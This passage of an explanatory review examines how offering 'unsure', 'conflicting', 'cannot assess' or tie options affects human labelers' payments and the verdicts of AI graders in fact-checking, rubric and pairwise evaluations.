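| One correct, two "unsure" | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one "unsure" | 100 cents |
| Three correct | 125 cents |
| Any wrong answer | 0 |

A labeler who has two check items right and is 70% sure about the third should skip it. Skipping secures 100 cents, while answering gives a 70% chance of 125 cents, which is worth 87.5 cents on average. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 112.5 cents, so the labeler should answer. The two choices are equal at 80%. In general, answering with confidence p multiplies the expected payment by

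p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

This is greater than 1 only if p is greater than T. Labelers do not know which items are checks, so they earn the most by following the same rule on every item.

In Shah and Zhou's example, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, which sets T at 50%. That would not work for pass/fail grading, because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 50%, so labelers would never have a reason to skip. With two labels, T has to be well above 50%.

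Shah and Zhou proved that no other payment rule both rewards labelers for following the threshold and pays the minimum to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. Adding up the payments for each check item can also reward honest skipping, but it pays more to people who do no work. In the example above, a labeler who flips a coin on every item would earn an average of 62.5 cents if the payments were added and about 16 cents if they were multiplied. Someone who marks everything "unsure" would earn 100 cents under addition and 64 under multiplication.

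The scheme heavily penalizes honest mistakes, however. With ten check items, a labeler who is correctly 95% sure of each answer has only a 60% chance of being paid more than the minimum. Cautious labelers may choose "unsure" even when their confidence is well above the threshold. When failures are rare, the check items should still include about as many fails as passes. If 95% of them deserved a pass, a labeler who passed everything unread would be right 95% of the time.

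The scheme also applies one threshold to both labels, although a wrong fail may do more harm than a wrong pass. In the worked example from the theory of costs, a grader should fail an item only if it deserves a fail with probability above 0.875, and pass it if that probability is below 0.5. A team could reproduce these thresholds by multiplying the payment by 1/0.875 (about 1.14) for a correct fail and by 1/0.5 (2) for a correct pass.

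Shah and Zhou tested their payment schemes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people for small tasks, in experiments covering more than 900 worker-task pairs. The schemes often at least doubled the quality of the labels without raising the total cost. But they compared their schemes with conventional forms and payments, so the results do not separate the effect of the "unsure" option from the effect of the money.

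### When paying for "unsure" saves money

Every paid "unsure" leaves less money for definite labels. Ding and Zhou worked out when the trade is worthwhile for a team that takes a majority vote among several labelers. In their model, each labeler has a fixed chance of being right, and the average chance is μ, which must be above one half. The number of labelers that guarantees a reliable majority then grows roughly in proportion to

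1 / (2μ − 1)²

Now suppose only labelers whose chance of being right is at least T give a definite label, and that these are a share η of all labelers. If "unsure" costs the team as much as a definite label, the number it must pay becomes roughly proportional to

1 / ((2T − 1)² η)

A higher T makes each label more informative, but it also lowers η, so the team pays for more "unsure" answers. The table applies the two formulas to three invented crowds, each right 60% of the time on average. The costs are relative, not actual numbers of labelers.

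| Crowd | Who gives definite labels | Cost without "unsure" | Cost with "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% are right 90% of the time, 80% are right 52.5% of the time | The better 20% | 25 | about 8 |
| 30% are right 67% of the time, 70% are right 57% of the time | The better 30% | 25 | about 29 |
| All are right 60% of the time | A random half | 25 | 50 |

The option saves money when ability varies widely and the people who say "unsure" are the weaker labelers. It wastes money when everyone is about equally good, or when confidence has little to do with ability. Ding and Zhou also derive a threshold from the average ability and its variance σ²:

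T = μ + ½√(1 − √(1 − 4σ²))

If labelers' average ability is 52%, for example, T should be about 68% when the standard deviation of ability is 22 percentage points, and about 79% when it is 35 points. The theory was tested only on simulated labelers, where the savings were greatest when ability varied most.

Real labelers may not know how good they are. According to the review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), several studies found that labelers' confidence is usually reliable, but that unskilled labelers, whom the option is meant to filter out, tend to overestimate themselves. Ding and Zhou therefore suggest starting with a few check items and keeping only the labelers who get them all right.

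A more basic limitation is that the model treats all items as equally hard, so "unsure" can only separate good labelers from weak ones. If a recording stops before the end of a visit, even the best labelers should say "unsure", and hiring more of them will not help. The model counts the money spent on those answers as wasted, but a team that can look for the rest of the recording may find "unsure" more useful than a guess.

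Ding and Zhou mention that teams without enough check items could pay 1 for a label that matches the majority, 0 for one that doesn't, and T for "unsure". This could discourage labelers from failing notes that deserve to fail. Suppose T is 0.8 and a labeler is 90% sure that a note omits an emergency instruction, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that most of the other labelers will notice. "Fail" is then worth 0.4 on average, "pass" 0.6 and "unsure" 0.8, so the labeler earns most by choosing "unsure" despite being 90% sure of the error.

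### When both labels are correct

Shah and Zhou's payment rule requires every question to have exactly one correct answer, but many grading questions have no single correct answer. For example, a careful labeler may find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable for the scribe's note that reads "return precautions discussed". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this condition rating indeterminacy. It proposes collecting a response set from each labeler, which contains all the labels that the labeler considers reasonable.

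If f is the chance that a labeler who finds both labels reasonable picks "fail" under forced choice, then

share choosing "fail" = (share with fail only) + f × (share with both)

Guerdan and colleagues write the general form, for any number of labels, as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of labelers who hold each response set, E is the probability that inattention turns one set into another, and F is the probability of picking each label from a set. O is the resulting distribution of forced-choice answers. The two-label equation leaves out inattention.

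The forced-choice answers alone are not enough to determine θ, because different combinations can produce the same result. The table shows this for 100 invented labelers and two AI graders, each asked about the note 100 times.

| | Pass only | Fail only | Both | Chance of picking "fail" when both fit | "Fail" under forced choice | Response sets that include "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 30 | 70 |
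| AI grader A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 60 | 70 |
| AI grader B | 70 | 30 | 0 | – | 30 | 30 |

Grader A and the people rate the same labels as reasonable, but A resolves doubtful cases differently. Grader B never rates both labels as reasonable, but its forced choices match the people's exactly, so a team that selects a grader by forced-choice agreement with people would pick B. If the team then marks an item as failing whenever at least half of the response sets include "fail", B would miss this note, while A and the human labelers would flag it.

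The tests on real rating tasks found the same problem. The 31% performance loss mentioned earlier, from choosing an AI grader by forced-choice agreement, was the worst case. In an example from the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced-choice agreement.

Guerdan and colleagues also found in simulations that forced choice understates how common a property such as toxicity is, compared with response sets. This is largely because of how response sets are counted. Labelers who pick "fail" under forced choice should also include it in their response sets, and some who pick "pass" will include it too, so the share for "fail" can rise but not fall. The same is true for "pass". The comparison does not show that the additional fails are correct, and a team still has to decide what share of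 labelers must find "fail" reasonable before it acts on an item.

When a dataset combines "unsure" answers with another category, it can be impossible to tell which AI grader agrees more often with people. The version of the Civil Comments data that Guerdan and colleagues used combines "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they tried different assumptions about how many labelers in that category would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people about whether to suppress a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6% of the time. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%, respectively.

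A team with old forced-choice labels does not have to relabel everything. According to the repository's guidance, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to estimate the response sets for the rest reasonably well. According to the same guidance, response sets may also be easier for labelers on yes/no questions because they no longer have to agonize over a single answer, but this needs more research.

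### "Choose all that apply" or "uncertain"

Selecting every reasonable label and choosing "uncertain" both let a labeler avoid an arbitrary choice, but they preserve different information.

| Situation | "Choose all that apply" | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric allows both pass and fail | Both labels | "Uncertain", with no sign that the rubric is the cause |
| The recording stops too early | Both labels or none, depending on the labeler | "Uncertain" |
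| The labeler leans toward fail but has doubts | "Fail" or both labels | "Fail" or "uncertain"; the second choice hides the leaning |
| Two of five severity levels are reasonable | Those two levels | "Uncertain", with no record of which two |

"Choose all that apply" is therefore better suited to unclear rubrics and to scales with several levels, while "uncertain" is better suited to missing evidence. Neither option records how strongly a labeler leans toward one answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) tested how losing this information affects models trained on the labels. The researchers collected the probabilities labelers assigned to different labels, then simulated a simpler form by keeping only the two most probable labels and weighting them equally. Models learned better from the original probabilities.

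"Choose all that apply" also lets labelers save effort by ticking the first reasonable label and stopping. Kern and colleagues' single-screen form had this weakness and produced the fewest adverse labels. To avoid this shortcut, Pavlovic and colleagues had labelers answer separately for each digit.

The same approach would work for pass/fail grading. The form could ask, "Would 'pass' be a reasonable label?" and "Would 'fail' be a reasonable label?", and labelers would answer each with "yes", "no" or "can't tell from this record". Two "yes" answers would mean that the rubric allows both labels, and two "can't tell" answers would mean that evidence is missing. The form takes longer because it has twice as many questions. Since labelers in Kern's experiment found less hate speech when they were asked about it second, the team should ask about "fail" first for a random half of the items.

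## Giving AI graders an "uncertain" verdict on a single item

AI graders decline to decide too rarely on some tasks and too often on others. The wording of the prompt can matter more than whether it offers an "uncertain" label. Published tests do not yet show whether offering that label makes graders give the adverse label less often. The most detailed evidence comes from automated fact-checking, in which a grader reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it.

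### Adding "conflicting" to a fact-checker's verdicts

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu gave 285 claims to a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini). The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that human annotators had checked against evidence from the web. The models were given the annotators' evidence with each claim and did not search for their own. The annotators had found the evidence conflicting for 150 claims, insufficient for 35 and clear for 100 (50 supported and 50 refuted). The panel decided by majority vote.

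In one run the panel could answer "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence". In another it could also answer "conflicting".

| | Three verdicts | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Took a side on a conflicting claim | 88.7% | 18.7% |
| Correct on a clear claim | 95% | 78% |
| Took a side on any claim (coverage) | 84.6% | 39.6% |
| Wrong when it took a side | 60.6% | 31.0% |

Even with three verdicts, the panel could decline to take a side, but it rarely did so on claims with conflicting evidence. "Not enough evidence" poorly describes a claim with plenty of evidence on both sides. A third option meant for missing evidence may therefore do little to capture other kinds of doubt.

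The new label also had a cost. The panel called 17 of the 100 clear claims "conflicting", which matches the 17-point fall in accuracy.

The loss of correct verdicts on clear claims would matter more in ordinary use, where conflicting claims are less common than in the sample, which is more than half conflicting. AVeriTeC's full development set has 38 conflicting claims, 35 with insufficient evidence and 427 clear ones. If the panel's rates held there, adding "conflicting" would prevent about 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and lose about 73 correct verdicts on clear ones. The estimate is rough because about 70% of the clear claims in the full set are refuted, compared with half in the sample.

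"Refutes" is the closest thing to an adverse label in this task. The study counts "supports" and "refutes" together, so its figures don't show which of them had more verdicts change to "conflicting". Anyone could work this out from the models' raw outputs, which are public.

### The label and the instructions around it

The two runs differed in their instructions as well as in the extra label. The four-verdict prompt lists four situations that call for "conflicting", such as a claim that is literally true but leaves out important context. It gives three examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". It also forbids graders from labeling such a case "refutes", even if the claim is mostly misleading, but has no similar ban on "supports". The prompt therefore discourages "refutes", so the fall from 88.7% to 18.7% combines the effects of the extra label and the instructions.

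Xu measured the effect of the instructions on four newer models, each grading alone. The table shows how often each model took a side on a conflicting claim under three versions of the four-verdict prompt. The middle version keeps a definition of "conflicting" and the ban, but drops the four situations and the examples. The shortest version only names the four labels and describes each in a few words.

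| Grader | Detailed instructions | Definition and ban | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 34% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% |

On average, the models took a side about twice as often when the prompt only named the labels as when it gave the full instructions. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a definition and a ban worked nearly as well as the full instructions. For gpt-oss-120b, they worked hardly better than the labels alone, so only the examples and listed situations seem to have helped.

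The effect of the label itself is harder to estimate because the study includes no three-verdict results for these models. With three verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own took a side on 84% of the conflicting claims. If the newer models would have taken a side at the same rate, naming a fourth label lowers that rate by about 22 points, and detailed instructions lower it by another 30.

With detailed instructions, the models also labeled clear claims "conflicting" more often. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 9% of clear claims with the full prompt and on almost none with only the labels. Mistral Small 4 did so on 18% and about 3%, respectively. (One passage in the paper describes this change as a decrease, but its figures and another passage point to an increase.) The instructions therefore seem to have made the models less likely to take a side, even where the evidence was clear.

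With detailed instructions, the four models also took a side on 9% to 29% of the claims with insufficient evidence, although they could have answered "not enough evidence". Each figure rests on only 35 claims. Xu also built a second test by joining sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia article, so that one sentence supported the claim and the other refuted it. In that test, three of the four models took a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. This comparison is less reliable, because some edits were probably updates, and a grader could reasonably trust the newer sentence.

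The company that hosts a model may affect how often the model uses a label. When Xu sent the same prompt to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, the verdicts agreed on 217 of 279 claims. The model took a side on 48% of the conflicting claims through one service and 39% through the other. The gap between those rates could be due to chance, but a team comparing two label sets should still use the same host for both.

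### Noticing a conflict and still taking a side

A grader might take a side because it overlooked the opposing evidence. To test this, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without mentioning verdicts. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both significant support and significant refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On clear claims they had graded correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The test was not valid for the other two models, because they failed to report a conflict in nearly half of the claims they had labeled "conflicting".

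In a second test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with that list in its context. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 and had listed evidence against its verdict for 23 of them.

These results suggest that the two models usually noticed the opposing evidence. They don't suggest that the models' verdicts were unreasonable, because a careful grader can find evidence on both sides and conclude that one side is much stronger. For example, the original panel's verdict was "refutes" for the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The annotators labeled the evidence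 conflicting, but many readers would still accept the panel's verdict.

People disagree about such cases too. Two reviewers independently applied the same written rules to 20 claims. One judged three claims to be "conflicting" and the other judged two, with no overlap. AVeriTeC reports substantial agreement among its annotators overall, but not how well they agreed on "conflicting". Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence.

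Making a grader list the evidence before giving a verdict reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but it can also make a grader mislabel clear claims as conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but called 11 more of the 100 clear claims "conflicting". Only gpt-oss-120b improved without an increase in false conflicts, giving 14 fewer one-sided verdicts.

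### Majority votes and lone dissenters

A majority vote can hide one grader's doubt. With four verdicts to choose from, the original panel took a side on 28 conflicting claims, and all three votes are available for 27 of them. The panel was unanimous on 14 of these, and on the other 13, two members outvoted a third who had declined to take a side.

Xu also tried a rule that makes the panel answer "conflicting" if any member does. The share of conflicting claims on which the panel took a side fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but the panel's accuracy on clear claims fell from 78% to 67%. In the full development set, this rule would prevent about three one-sided verdicts and lose about 47 correct ones. It would make sense only where one-sided verdicts do great harm or where reviewers can handle many false alarms.

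Adding graders does not necessarily make a system more cautious. With three verdicts, the panel took a side slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did alone (88.7% against 84.0%), mainly because its members tended to make the same mistake. On the Wikipedia test, the panel and the single model both took a side 77% of the time. A confidence cutoff would not have solved the problem either, because the four-verdict panel was almost as confident when it took a side on a conflicting claim (0.90 on average) as when it correctly took a side on a clear one (0.93).

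### "Cannot assess" in rubrics

Graders that apply rubrics seldom use a "cannot assess" label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI graders with people on 5,003 judgments, each of which applied one criterion to one text. Three graders were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two were JEV and Perplexity's Decider, similar systems that return only probabilities.

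In 1,225 of these judgments, the graders applied yes/no criteria to students' chemistry answers and a chatbot's replies about health. In the other 3,778, they judged essays, dialogues and general answers, mostly on scales of three to five levels. The table shows how often each grader declined to judge.

| Grader | Chemistry and health (1,225) | Recovery from errors in dialogue (25) | All other judgments (3,753) |
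|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| JEV | 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Decider | 0 | 18 | 18 |

No grader used the "cannot assess" label on the chemistry and health criteria. The three language models each disagreed with the human labels on 22% to 25% of these judgments, so they had many occasions for doubt. But the rubric defined the label as insufficient evidence to decide, with the instruction "use rarely". The graders also had the student's or chatbot's full answer, so evidence was seldom missing. Their mistakes were more likely to come from misreading the answer or from an unclear criterion, neither of which the label covered.

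The uncertain option on the rating scales was labeled "Cannot assess / not applicable". More than half of its uses came from a single criterion, that a dialogue system "is able to recover from errors that it makes", which can't be judged if the system made no errors. The people who rated these dialogues could also answer "not applicable" and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that the system had made no error. The AI graders declined to judge more often than people did, on 44% to 80% of the dialogues.

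JEV declined to judge dialogues more often when more human raters had answered "not applicable". It declined all seven dialogues for which at least two of the five raters had given that answer, seven of the eight for which one had, and three of the ten for which none had. For all eight dialogues it judged, JEV answered that the system couldn't recover from errors, and the human raters disagreed. JEV also declined to judge the factual correctness of eight general answers, most of which contained few facts to check. One read, "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help."

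Graders can thus use a third option sensibly when its meaning fits the case. However, the wording may not explain the contrast between the two kinds of criteria, because the texts, scales and instructions also differed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by using the same wording for both.

### The effect on adverse verdicts

No published study seems to compare a safety grader with and without an "unclear" grade. The closest available evidence comes from JEV and the Decider, which graded the chemistry and health answers in two formats with the same instruction and definitions. One format offered only "yes" and "no", and the other added "cannot assess". The table shows how often they gave the adverse label, which here means that an answer did not meet the criterion.

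| Grader and material | Not met, two labels | Not met, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, chemistry | 32.1% | 33.5% |
| JEV, health | 39.9% | 40.1% |
| Decider, chemistry | 37.1% | 37.0% |
| Decider, health | 36.0% | 35.0% |

The adverse share changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. Since neither grader ever chose "cannot assess", this tests whether a third label shifts the threshold merely by being available, as "not proven" might for jurors. The results show no sign of such a shift. The health material is close to what a safety grader would see, because some of its criteria concern how a chatbot handles emergencies.

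But the result may not hold for a language model that writes out its reasons, or for a grader with a label that better fits its uncertainty. The two formats also compute probabilities differently, which could hide a small effect, and the phrase "use rarely" discouraged use of the label.

### Added options in surveys and quizzes

Early research on added options treated language models as survey respondents. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on pairs of survey questions that differed only in form, and drew 50 answers to each. One experiment added "don't know" to 126 questions, most of which already had a middle answer. When people get this option, some who have no opinion choose it instead of the middle answer.

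Five of the nine models also chose the middle answer less often, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Three showed no clear change, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the middle answer 12 points more often.

Like people, six of the nine models chose the moderate answers on either side more often when the middle answer was removed, by 12 to 26 points. This is limited evidence that the models respond as people do, because any model that would have chosen the middle answer had to choose another. Misspelled words, which hardly affect people's answers, also significantly changed how every model answered at least some kinds of question. Adding an option can therefore shift a model's answers simply because the form has changed, even if the option's meaning has no effect. All nine models are now several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to current graders.

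Some newer models choose an added "uncertain" option too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested adding "Unknown" to true/false and multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" 38.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%. If its other answers stayed the same, it had correctly answered about 58% of those "Unknown" questions without the option.

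The model's "Unknown" answers only partly reflect uncertainty. On questions that the model had answered correctly 98.8% of the time, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time. Luce's rule with a fixed weight for the new option would predict more "Unknown" answers to easy questions, so uncertainty must matter. But in another comparison, where the model had been right only 69.7% of the time, it chose "Unknown" on only 7.4% of questions, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word, and concluded that the presence of an extra option mattered more than its meaning.

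Declining to answer a quiz differs somewhat from declining to grade, because a grader can see the material it is judging, while a model answering a quiz must rely on what it learned in training. Even so, both results are reasons not to assume that AI graders will always underuse an "uncertain" label.

### Rewards for guessing

In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes this argument and tests a remedy. Guessing also never hurts a labeler who earns nothing for "unsure", or a grader whose developers measure only how often it gives the correct definite label.

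The proposed remedy is to state in the prompt a scoring rule that gives credit t for abstaining. As with Shah and Zhou's payments to labelers, answering is then better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above a threshold, here t. The rule is equivalent to giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3.

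Moon tested this rule on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using 500 short factual questions. In some prompts, the model also had to reply with "only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
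| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line offering "I abstain" greatly increased abstention, even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, and without the line it slightly reduced abstention. An instruction only to keep the reply short also reduced abstention, so the models probably responded to the offer of "I abstain" rather than to the shorter format.

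Small models can have good reason to abstain often. With t at 0.5 and the extra line, the released version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% right, so abstaining earned it a higher score than answering would have. But how often it abstained should still have depended on the reward, and it hardly did.

One reason might be that the models could not tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by telling them the probability that their answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only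 about three percentage points.

The largest commercial models seem to respond more to t, though not accurately. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

A rubric may therefore work better if it describes when to answer "uncertain" than if it states that a wrong fail is four times as bad as a wrong pass. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on conflicting claims about half as often once the prompt defined "conflicting" and told them not to reduce it to "refutes". But nobody seems to have tested stated penalties on a grader that chooses between pass, fail and "uncertain".

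### How far training explains the pattern

If training rewards guessing, graders should underuse every label that avoids a definite answer. The fact-checking results fit this prediction, because the models took a side both when the evidence conflicted and when it was insufficient. Moon found some direct evidence that training increases confidence. All four small models became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions when developers moved from training on example answers to training on preferences between answers. Their accuracy hardly changed, but the probability they gave to their chosen answer rose by about nine percentage points relative to it.

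But a learned habit of guessing can't be the whole explanation. The same small models abstained on more than half of the questions when one line was added to the prompt, even with no reward for abstaining. Their scores under the stated rule at t = 0.75 also improved during the stage of training that made them more overconfident. Training may explain how often models abstain by default, but the wording of the prompt can make them abstain more or less.

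Models also abstain at very different rates under identical instructions. With t at 0.75 and no "I abstain" line, the released version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 70% of questions and the released version of Tulu 3 8B on 4%. With the line, Phi-4 abstained on 40% and OLMo 2 32B on 98%. Replacing a grader will therefore probably change the share of "uncertain" labels, even if the rubric and the outputs stay the same.

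## Letting AI graders call a tie between two answers

With a tie option, AI graders don't have to pick a winner between two equally good answers, but they can also call a tie when one answer is better. How often they do this depends heavily on the prompt's tie-breaking rules.

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers to the same request and names the better one. Either choice gives one answer a loss, so no single label is the adverse one. The effect of allowing ties therefore depends on whether they mainly remove deserved or undeserved losses.

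### What a tie can mean

When a grader calls a tie between two drafts of the scribe's note, the label doesn't show why. The drafts may be equally good. The grader may be unable to determine which is better, for example because one has the emergency instruction and the other has a more accurate medication list. Or it may detect that one draft is better but call a tie anyway because the prompt discouraged fine distinctions.

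*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices between two answers can't show how many pairs are ties. A grader that picks A 60 times out of 100 may prefer A in 60 cases and B in 40. Or it may prefer A in 20 cases and consider the other 80 ties, which it splits evenly between A and B. Similarly, forced choices can't show how many labelers find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable.

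Graders also tend to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. Researchers check for it by having the grader judge each pair once in each order. If position bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer shown first, averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes it. For example, a grader that picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second would pick A about 62% of the time without the bias.

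### The same comparisons with and without a tie option

In an early test, *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 language models judge one another's advice on personal conflicts. Before the main study, the researchers tried four sets of options, with and without degrees of preference and with and without a tie. Leaving out the tie made verdicts slightly more consistent across the two orders of the answers at some settings, but made hardly any difference at the setting they chose. They dropped the tie option to "force" the models to take sides.

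That trial used only three responses to one dilemma, and one was deliberately generic. With the chosen options, verdicts agreed across the two orders about 80% of the time in the trial but only 49% in the main study. The researchers then counted each contradictory pair of verdicts as a tie, so about half of the comparisons ended as ties anyway.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Four graders compared 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders, with and without an "Equal" option. The researchers first made the summaries similar in length, because graders otherwise preferred the longer one 74% of the time. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries. The table shows how often a grader's two verdicts on a pair disagreed.

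| Grader | Article first, no tie | Article first, tie allowed | Article last, no tie | Article last, tie allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 38.6% | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 32.7% | 30.8% |

Disagreement rose in six of the eight comparisons. Part of the rise may come from simply having a third label, because a grader that picks labels at random disagrees with itself half the time with two labels and two thirds of the time with three. The disagreements also became milder. With the article first, GPT-5-mini named opposite winners in the two orders on 27.1% of pairs without the tie option and 12.8% with it. On another 26.4%, it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

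With the article first, adding an "Equal" label made DeepSeek-V3.1 pick the first summary 84.5% of the time, up from 75.6%, though it chose "Equal" on only one of the 1,200 pairs. With the article last, the label changed little. The yes/no graders JEV and Decider also barely changed when they had a "cannot assess" label, which they never used. Because a label can increase position bias even when a grader almost never chooses it, a team that corrects for this bias should measure it again after adding a tie option.

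Zarei and colleagues had graders compare summaries on four separate criteria. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower when the graders first wrote an analysis of the summaries and could call a tie than when they had neither the analysis nor the tie option. However, with both, they called a tie in both orders of the summaries on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and named the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%. With the analysis but no tie option, they named the same winner both times on 37% to 73%.

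Some of those extra winners were probably luck, since a grader that picks at random names the same winner twice half of the time. Nobody compared the verdicts with human judgments, so the study can't show how many of the extra winners were right.

### Pairs that should tie and pairs that should not

To tell good ties from bad ones, researchers need pairs for which they know the right verdict. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built such a collection, called TraceJudgeBench. In most pairs, one answer is plain and the other carries source titles, citation markers or similar decoration. The main groups are:

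- **Equal pairs (400).** The content is the same, so the grader should call a tie.
- **Near-equal pairs (100).** The plain answer is slightly more specific. At least one of two human annotators called a tie on 96 of them.
- **Pairs with a real gap (100).** Both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the decorated one omits or weakens a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs and called a tie in the other nine.
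- **Pairs with an error (150).** One answer is wrong.

In one pair with a real difference between the answers, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, Mexico, and describe the Mascogos who live there, but only the plain answer connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

The researchers tested five prompts, from the mildest to the strictest. A tie was available in all of them.

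1. Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good.
2. Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
3. Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
4. Judge correctness first. If both answers are correct, more complete support or more specific reasoning may decide, but presentation may not.
5. Call a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if their support or reasoning differs.

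Even when they could call a tie, graders often preferred the decorated answer under the first prompt. On equal pairs about general knowledge, GPT-5.5 did so in 86% of verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. Under the fifth prompt, all three called a tie every time.

On the near-equal pairs, the decorated answer was slightly worse, but under the first prompt it won 50.5% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, 24.5% of DeepSeek's and 10% of Claude's. The second prompt's mild warning reduced all three figures to zero, and the stricter prompts only added ties. Claude's tie rate, for example, rose from 80.5% under the second prompt to 93%, 98.5% and 100% under the next three. Most of these ties were reasonable, because the annotators also saw little difference between the answers.

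Under the stricter prompts, graders sometimes called a tie despite a real gap between the two answers. The table gives the share of verdicts on these pairs that were ties. Nearly all the other verdicts correctly favored the plain answer.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Better overall | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
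| 2. Mild warning | 0% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3. Ignore presentation | 1% | 9% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 4. Correctness first | 1% | 28.5% | 21% | 8% | 57% |
| 5. Same conclusion, so tie | 98% | 89% | 85% | 74.5% | 48% |

The jump under the fifth prompt occurs mostly because graders follow its instruction to ignore the kind of difference these pairs contain. The results under the fourth prompt are more informative. Graders could choose between two correct answers based on which had more complete support, yet Claude and DeepSeek called a tie in more than a fifth of their verdicts and Gemma in more than half.

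Most of these ties were on pairs that people had not judged equal. Under the fourth prompt, Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs in at least one order, and only five of those were among the nine that the annotators had tied. A random choice of 42 pairs would have included about four of the nine.

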